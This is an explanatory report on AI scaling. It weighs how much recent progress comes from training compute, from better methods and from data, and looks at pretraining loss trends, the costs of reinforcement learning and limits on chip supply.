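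Such growth quickly uses up any one-off gain. If the need for text grows 2.2× a year, a method that makes text go five times as far delays a shortage by two years. The 300-trillion-token estimate already includes a gain from repeating text, so developers can't count that gain again. Most of the promising methods have worked only in models trained with thousands of times less compute than frontier models.

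The opposing view, which Villalobos and colleagues hold despite their forecast, is that developers have hardly begun to use computing to make up for limited data. They estimated that building larger models on a fixed stock of text could be worth up to 100 times more computing before the gains level off, or almost three years of growth at 5× a year. They also expected synthetic data and more efficient training to succeed as investment in them grew.

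This case is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify a model's answer and so add information that was not in the original text. Rewriting a web page adds no new facts about the world, and history and law have no comparable checker. A data shortage could therefore slow progress in general knowledge while models continue to improve quickly at programming.

Villalobos and colleagues noted that laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year on environments, while it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The $1 billion figure is a year older and covers only one kind of data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that computing is still the scarcer input.

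## How much of AI progress is owed to computing, and how much to better methods?

Developers also improve their network designs, training methods and data, which lets them reach the same capability with less computing. By most estimates, these improvements account for between a third and two-thirds of recent progress. The contributions of computing and methods cannot be fully separated, because some of the best methods help only in large training runs and because developers need chips to find new methods.

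### Putting methods and computing on one scale

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much computing they save. If last year's methods needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach a certain test score and this year's need a quarter of that, algorithmic progress was fourfold. A developer who used this year's methods and five times as much computing would have a model as good as one trained with last year's methods and 20 times as much computing. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 46% of that gain and computing for 54%.

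"Methods" here covers anything that lowers the computing needed, including better data. In the comparison of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, better data saved more computing than better model designs did.

It is hard to measure how much compute better methods have saved over many years. Developers often keep their training compute secret. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so few cover both old and new models. Computing and methods have also improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

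### Estimates from past models

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.83-fold saving each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total saving at about 22,000-fold and the growth in computing over the same period at seven orders of magnitude. By these figures, better methods account for 38% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude.

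The formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If those with the best methods also used the most computing, or the least, the formula would attribute some of the effect of one to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter, by one of the study's authors, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

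A later study took a different approach to both problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

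A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On the study's scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 12% and GPT-5 would score 90%.

Software searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they took no test in common, as long as other models link the tests they took. The published ECI uses the same method with a different scale, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025.

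The fit uses no information about dates or computing, so it doesn't assume steady progress. Even so, the capability of the best models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. But a single number can't capture every difference between models. Claude models, for example, did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test with images.

To separate methods from computing, Ho and colleagues assumed that

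C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come only from scale. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much computing adds 0.39 units. Getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through computing alone would have taken about 500 times as much.

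With k fixed, each model's b follows from its capability and training compute. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

That leaves roughly 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 units for computing. At the estimated k, this corresponds to training compute growing 4.5× a year, close to the growth Epoch AI has measured directly.

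The weak point is k, because it is estimated from 12 models from one company. The first two Llama generations give annual savings of 5× and 4×, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. A low k makes the formula attribute less of the progress to computing and more to better methods.

Reasoning models are another problem because they use extra computing to think before they answer, and F counts only training. The formula therefore credits the benefit of that extra computing to methods. In this study, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the pretraining compute. The change also made the models much more expensive to run.

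The timing of recent progress suggests that methods have mattered more since April 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen almost twice as fast since then as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in the training compute of frontier language models did not speed up comparably.

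### Catching up with older models

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, note how much computing the first model to reach it used, and look for later models that reached it with less. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU exam questions. The Epoch AI review puts the implied saving in computing at 2–5× a year.

Other comparisons give much higher rates. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives estimates from 16× to 60× per year. A critic replied that the result depends mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of computing, so almost any competent successor would look efficient next to their models.

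The high figures may still reflect how little computing others need to catch up with such models, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve. Because there are so few models to compare, this approach can also produce absurd results, including one estimate of 30,000× a year.

The review's own best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table shows how much of the progress would come from computing and how much from better methods if training compute grows 5× a year.

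| Estimate | Annual saving from better methods | Methods' share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | 2.83× | 39% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10× | 59% |
| Catch-up estimates | 16–60× | 63–72% |

The shares depend on the logarithms of the rates, so they differ much less than the rates do. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives a similar but slightly higher guess, with methods responsible for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress.

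### Methods that need scale

If methods became 10 times more efficient every year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The review's author finds this hard to believe, because the two networks are not that different.

Better data could explain part of the progress, especially text written by other models. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can take very little computing. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the BERT model it imitated and took 3% as much computing to train. But the 3% doesn't include the computing needed to train the larger model first.

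Another possibility is that some methods save more computing as training runs grow. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing it took to reach the same loss. A newer activation function reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. No change they tested reduced it by as much as a factor of two.

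The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the savings measured separately for four improvements gives a total of 3.55-fold, but reversing all four together showed a saving of only 1.33-fold.

The team then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the transformer arrived in 2017. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total efficiency gain to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

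To see what happens at larger scales, the team trained both types of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted a curve to the part of the loss that more computing can remove:

transformer: 86.2 / C<sup>0.093</sup>  
LSTM: 39.7 / C<sup>0.067</sup>

The transformer's loss falls faster as computing grows because its exponent is larger. With 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, its removable loss is 2.80. The LSTM reaches 2.80 when 39.7 / C<sup>0.067</sup> = 2.80, which gives C = 1.5×10<sup>17</sup>, or 15 times as much computing. The same calculation for larger runs gives these results.

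| Transformer's computing (FLOP) | Removable loss | Computing an LSTM needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.80 | 1.5×10<sup>17</sup> | 15× |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.83 | 9×10<sup>19</sup> | 91× |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.19 | 5×10<sup>22</sup> | 540× |

The method is the same in every row. The saving grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in computing only because the method works better in larger runs.

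There is no single correct way to divide the credit when the benefit of a better method depends on the amount of computing. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to a transformer trained with 10<sup>20</sup>. The new model is as good as an LSTM trained with more than five million times the original computing. If the developer changes the network first and the computing second, the transformer contributes a factor of 15, or 18% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If the computing comes first, the transformer contributes a factor of 540, or 41%.

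Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated that better methods had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Two changes account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The transformer contributed 352×, and Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more text contributed 3.7×, a gain that also grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes that advice as correcting one big mistake in settings that developers otherwise kept close to optimal.

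A total efficiency gain of 3,360× from better methods is about 2.1× a year, which would give methods 32% of the credit if training compute grows 5× a year. Even that rate depends on growth in computing. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2×.

If this is right, limits on chip supply would also slow algorithmic progress, and developers with small budgets would have gained far less from the past decade's inventions than the largest companies did.

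The evidence comes from very small models, though. Extrapolating from the experiments to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP spans several orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent greatly changes the estimate. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, moves the total saving from 3,360× to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×. The experiments also leave out better data and reinforcement learning, which may have contributed most of the gains since 2023.

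Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale matters less when developers compare methods over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the new methods seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale, the new methods match a model trained with the old methods and 2.5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

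The two results are close because computing only tripled between the models. The study of LSTMs and transformers covers a much larger increase in computing, so scale affects its result far more. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare models across small increases in computing, but the companies have not published the data that would settle this.

### What Anthropic disclosed

All the estimates based on past models depend on how much computing each one used, which outsiders often don't know. Epoch AI's database lists 1,102 notable models, but about half have no figure for training compute, according to Our World in Data, and many of these are among the newest leading models.

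In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and that public estimates were typically too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

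The statement is consistent with what Anthropic had earlier told the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

The word "most" may leave out the models most relevant to this question. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most capable models, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos also costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If an earlier model took 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, Mythos would have taken 1.5×10<sup>26</sup> on the same amount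 of text.

An outsider who assumes the wrong number format can double an estimate of training compute, because an H100 does twice as many operations a second with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on eight-bit numbers. After the disclosure, he thought it more likely that the company had used 16-bit numbers and half as much hardware.

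Overestimates of computing make methods look less important than they are. If a model reached its capability with a third of the computing that outsiders assumed, its methods must have been three times as efficient as they thought. The effect on annual rates depends on when the errors arose. If outsiders had always overestimated by a factor of three, the estimated rates would stay the same. If the error grew from nothing to a factor of three over three years, the true annual gain from methods would be 1.44 times the estimate, and the true annual growth in computing would be the estimate divided by 1.44. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the gain from methods would rise from 6× to 8.7× a year, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to 3.5× a year, and methods' share of progress would rise from 53% to 63%.

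That correction would apply only to regressions that relied heavily on inflated figures, and one company's disclosure can't show how far off the estimates for other companies are. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but that it can't see their data. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is 9.4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is accurate, OpenAI still uses several times as much computing for its largest models as Anthropic used for most of its own.

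### Inventing methods takes chips

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is small compared with Anthropic's budget. It would take an H100 69 million hours at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that spending is growing about 4× a year, while OpenAI's is growing 3×.

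Much of the money spent on computing goes to serving customers. But developers also use a lot of computing to test ideas, including many that fail, and a finished model's training compute doesn't include those tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the speed of research depends largely on how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how quickly it gets the results.

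Small experiments can miss the most valuable methods. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by only 10% in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but by a factor of four at 10<sup>25</sup>. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test might reject the design.

A small test can also overstate how well a method will work on larger models. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of computing, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two human researchers had closed 23%. But the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

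One simple model of research treats progress as a product of labour and computing:

rate of progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly guesses that four times as much labour with the same computing speeds up progress in methods by a factor of 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or 2.1, and that four times as much of both speeds it up by a factor of four. Under any formula in which progress depends on both labour and computing, part of the credit for new methods belongs to chips.

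Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used this formula to challenge an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing to test their additional ideas. Once he counts that computing separately, AI's share falls below 50%.

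If better methods account for 53% of the improvement in models, and research computing accounts for 45% of the improvement in methods, then chips account for about 71% of progress, directly or indirectly. That figure combines two uncertain estimates. It also counts all research computing as a contribution from chips, though developers could have used the same chips for larger training runs.

### Chinese laboratories

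China offers a partial test of how much chips matter, because export controls limit its access to the best ones. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and describes this as America's real advantage, rather than a lead of a few months in research.

The earlier estimates can be used to calculate how far Chinese models should lag behind American ones. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has the same methods as an American one but a ninth of the training compute. If compute were the only source of progress and grew 5× a year, the Chinese model would be 16 months behind. If methods also improve by 6× a year, the combined growth is 30× a year, and the Chinese model would be about eight months behind.

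A lag of a few months is shorter than either figure and is hard to reconcile with the view that computing explains nearly all of the progress.

But it doesn't show that chips matter little. The ninefold gap covers each country's entire stock, and American companies divide theirs among several competing laboratories and very many customers. The gap between the largest training runs could therefore be much smaller.

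Chinese laboratories also benefit from work that others have paid for, since they can read published research and train their models on the output of American models. DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute, but OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

Parrack expects computing to matter more in future. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of these systems and more experiments for them to learn from.

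## Are the returns to more computing falling?

In late 2024 many people in AI came to believe that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In November, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling it up had plateaued. Two years later, loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show pretraining improving again, but they don't show how much computing the improvement took. Much of the debate is now about reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have raised scores quickly but may be getting too expensive.

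Under the scaling-law formulas, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before. Nobody disputes that returns diminish in this sense, but there is still a question of whether the gains have become smaller than the formulas predict, or too small to justify their cost.

### GPT-4.5 and the supposed plateau

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By the summer of 2024 the best score had risen only from 126 to 130, so progress could easily seem to have stalled.

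GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the main example used to argue that returns were falling. Outsiders estimated that its training took about ten times as much computing as GPT-4's. It scored 138, the best result for a model without reasoning, but five points below o1, which was two months older. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Less than two months later, it released GPT-4.1, which matched GPT-4.5's score and cost $2 per million input tokens.

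GPT-4.5 looked worse than it was because it was compared with reasoning models. It scored 11 points higher than GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' estimate from Meta's Llama models implies that ten times the computing adds about nine points, so GPT-4.5 gained roughly as much as expected from its extra computing. But it seems to have gained very little from the two years of better methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

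### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. According to Kaplan, the proposal is that each company would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

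OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The table shows the values that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) took from the announcement, and the average probability (geometric mean) that each implies for the correct next token.

| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Model or forecast |
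|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

These losses are much lower than the roughly 1.9 in the earlier worked example because code is more predictable than ordinary web text. The last row is a guess. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

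METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data, with a break in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, seven times as fast. They left out one unreleased internal model. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

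The ratio is so sensitive because the loss fell unevenly during the slow period. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate. After that it hardly moved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models did not start to improve again on this measure until GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

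OpenAI's pretraining loss had stalled, as the sceptics said. But it fell by more than 0.1 in the following nine months, so the stall was not a limit of the method.

### Dates are not computing

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time rather than training compute, so it cannot show whether the returns to computing rose, fell or stayed the same. Raschka reads the chart as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but wrote that he would still like to see it plotted with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

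The flat stretch, for example, may show that OpenAI was making its models cheaper rather than wasting computing. The 2024 study of language models estimated that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2.83 each year. If that rate held, by December 2025 OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss with about 6% of GPT-4's training compute.

The steep stretch is just as hard to interpret. If the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 reduces the removable part from 0.41 to 0.26. At the rate in the earlier worked example, where each tenfold increase in computing cuts the removable part by a third, this takes about 13 times as much computing. If the unavoidable loss is 0.6, it takes about 40 times as much.

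Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 47 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Larger training runs could explain the whole fall since GPT-4 with no change in returns. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the training compute nor the unavoidable loss, and the constants come from models trained on web text.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

The two most obvious explanations are larger runs on newer chips and better training methods. Knowing the training compute for each of the 13 models would help to separate them. If OpenAI had only trained larger models, they would lie along a single curve of loss against training compute. Better methods would move the newer models below that curve. The separation would still be imperfect, because some methods only help in large runs.

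In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it solved its pretraining problems, on this account, it could apply all of this at once and catch up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. Five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for one more big run or several overlapping ones.

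Another possibility is that AI systems themselves have sped up the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. If something similar happened at OpenAI, it could have contributed to the fall in loss.

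If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the loss should go back to falling slowly once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements and spare chips. Help from AI should instead grow as the models get better, and should appear at other companies too.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, allowing a first comparison with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss values are not directly comparable. But Anthropic's steadier decline suggests that OpenAI's long stall, and therefore part of the sharp break, had causes specific to OpenAI.

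Finally, the break might be an artefact of the test. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small.

How a model divides text into tokens may also matter. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its system for doing this with GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose an old model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. A new model that splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, with the same loss per token, has a total of 864.5. It predicts the file 5% better, but a chart of loss per token would show no progress. Such an error could make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were, though it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

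Tests on other kinds of text would settle much of this. OpenAI has not published any, but in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models whose weights anyone can download on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts. All the texts were newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted for differences in tokens. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. This weakens the objection about code, although developers of open models may not have changed their training text in the same way as OpenAI.

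### Gains that pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss leaves out the benefits of both reinforcement learning and thinking before answering. Writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce the loss. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the capability of Anthropic's models, as measured by the ECI and in other ways, with almost no change in their loss. The three versions of Claude Sonnet are one example.

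OpenAI's models show the same thing. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, and so do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. But the two models in each pair have very different scores on Epoch AI's index.

| | Higher loss | Lower loss | Gain with lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | GPT-4: 126 | GPT-4.5: 138 | 11 |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.2: 153 | GPT-5.5: 159 | 5 |
| Gain at similar loss | 27 | 21 | |

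(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

Lower loss went with a higher score in both rows, but the differences between the rows are much larger. Those differences include the effects of everything OpenAI changed besides pretraining loss, from reinforcement learning to the amount of reasoning per question. Better reinforcement learning may also explain part of the five-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so the table probably overstates how much lower loss contributed to that gap.

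Ivanov estimated these other gains using his 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from eight billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that progress would have happened without any fall in loss.

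If the same holds for closed models, a limit on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks this is far from certain. His formula describes a period when companies could improve both pretraining and the stages after it, and they might put much more effort into those later stages if pretraining hit a limit.

These other gains may explain why neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster. In a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise scores while the loss stays flat. They think the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

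On this account, OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mainly from reasoning, and its gains since then owe more to pretraining. The scores fit this. GPT-5.5 came out four and a half months after GPT-5.2 and scored five points higher, a rate of about 15 points a year. That rate is close to the existing trend, even though the loss fell about as much as it had between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

### The trend in capability scores

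Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. The endpoints give similar rates. Reasoning models rose from 137 (o1-mini, September 2024) to 162 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), while models without reasoning took almost two years to rise from 126 (GPT-4) to 138 (GPT-4.5). Ivanov cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier.

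The best ECI score was 155 in December 2025 and rose seven points in the next six months. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected progress to level off by the end of 2025 unless a new architecture came along. The commenter argued that the scaling laws for pretraining "had been exhausted" and that most evidence showed reasoning and reinforcement learning reaching plateaus too.

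Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the faster trend depends on the choice of test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of capability, then checked each curve's predictions against the later results. On three measures (the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of tasks that models can complete), two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the results best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

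The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a change in the trend. But the three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

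The overall trend also combines companies whose progress accelerated at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the scores by laboratory and finds that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Because each company accelerated once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

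That would mean AI research assistants caused less of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, leans towards METR's view that AI labour caused most of it, but thinks some of it came from progress becoming easier, as happened with reinforcement learning. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because each company gains from adopting reinforcement learning only once, while gains from AI labour could keep growing.

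### Is each step becoming too expensive?

Ord has made the most detailed case that recent gains will be hard to repeat. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts, published by OpenAI with o1, of the model's accuracy on the AIME maths competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing at inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take roughly 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning.

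Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that achieving the same gain through inference would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference, Ord put the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning compute at a million times.

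Developers could afford the first increases in computing for reinforcement learning because it started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Ord estimated that companies had about one tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning used as much computing as pretraining, and could manage perhaps one more after that.

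Longer reasoning has a different problem, because its cost recurs with every question, while developers can spread the cost of training over many questions. A model that writes ten times as many tokens costs about ten times as much to run. Ord found that some models working on long tasks already cost nearly as much per hour as a person.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent gains. A commenter suggested comparing how quickly the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles with how quickly the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. METR measures that length by how long the tasks take people.

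Suppose task length doubles every seven months. If the cost per task also doubles every seven months, a model's cost per hour of human work stays the same. If the cost per task doubles every four months, then after 28 months the tasks are 16 times as long but cost 128 times as much. The model's cost per hour of human work is then eight times as high, so the progress would depend partly on higher spending per hour.

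Another reply is that high costs don't last. If the price of a given level of ability falls by 90% a year, a system that is 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in two years. Rising costs would then delay the economic effects of a new ability without preventing them. A longer task may also be worth more than several short ones that take a person the same total time. If so, customers would pay more per hour for it.

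Ord's figures for reinforcement learning come from one 2024 model and one maths test, and Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed that the returns depend on the method. The renewed fall in OpenAI's loss also shows that developers can improve models without a millionfold increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning.

None of these replies changes the basic arithmetic. Spending on reinforcement learning can catch up with spending on pretraining only once. After that, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and each later one makes it nearly ten times as expensive. The continued rise in scores during 2026 doesn't count against Ord's argument, because he expected only a slight slowdown that year and a noticeable one from 2027.

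## What could stop the supply of computing from growing?

In late 2026, the supply of chips limits the growth of computing more than anything else, and memory is their scarcest component. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing 2.5× a year, while TSMC and ASML plan to expand key parts of the supply chain by 30–40% a year. Better chips make up some of the difference, and factories make up more by switching capacity from phone and laptop parts to parts for AI chips. They will run out of capacity to switch, possibly around 2030.

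| Limit | Current size | Growth | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 130,000 wafers a month | 1.4× a year planned | Already short |
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly sold out | Spending nearly tripled in 2025 | Now, probably through 2027 |
| ASML's most advanced machines | About 65 a year | 1.3× a year planned | 2027–2028 |
| Electricity for AI | Tens of gigawatts | About 1.8× a year | Varies by site |
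| Length of training runs | Months | 1.4× a year | About 2027 |
| Anthropic's computing bill | Nearly $10 billion a quarter | 4× a year | When revenue growth slows |
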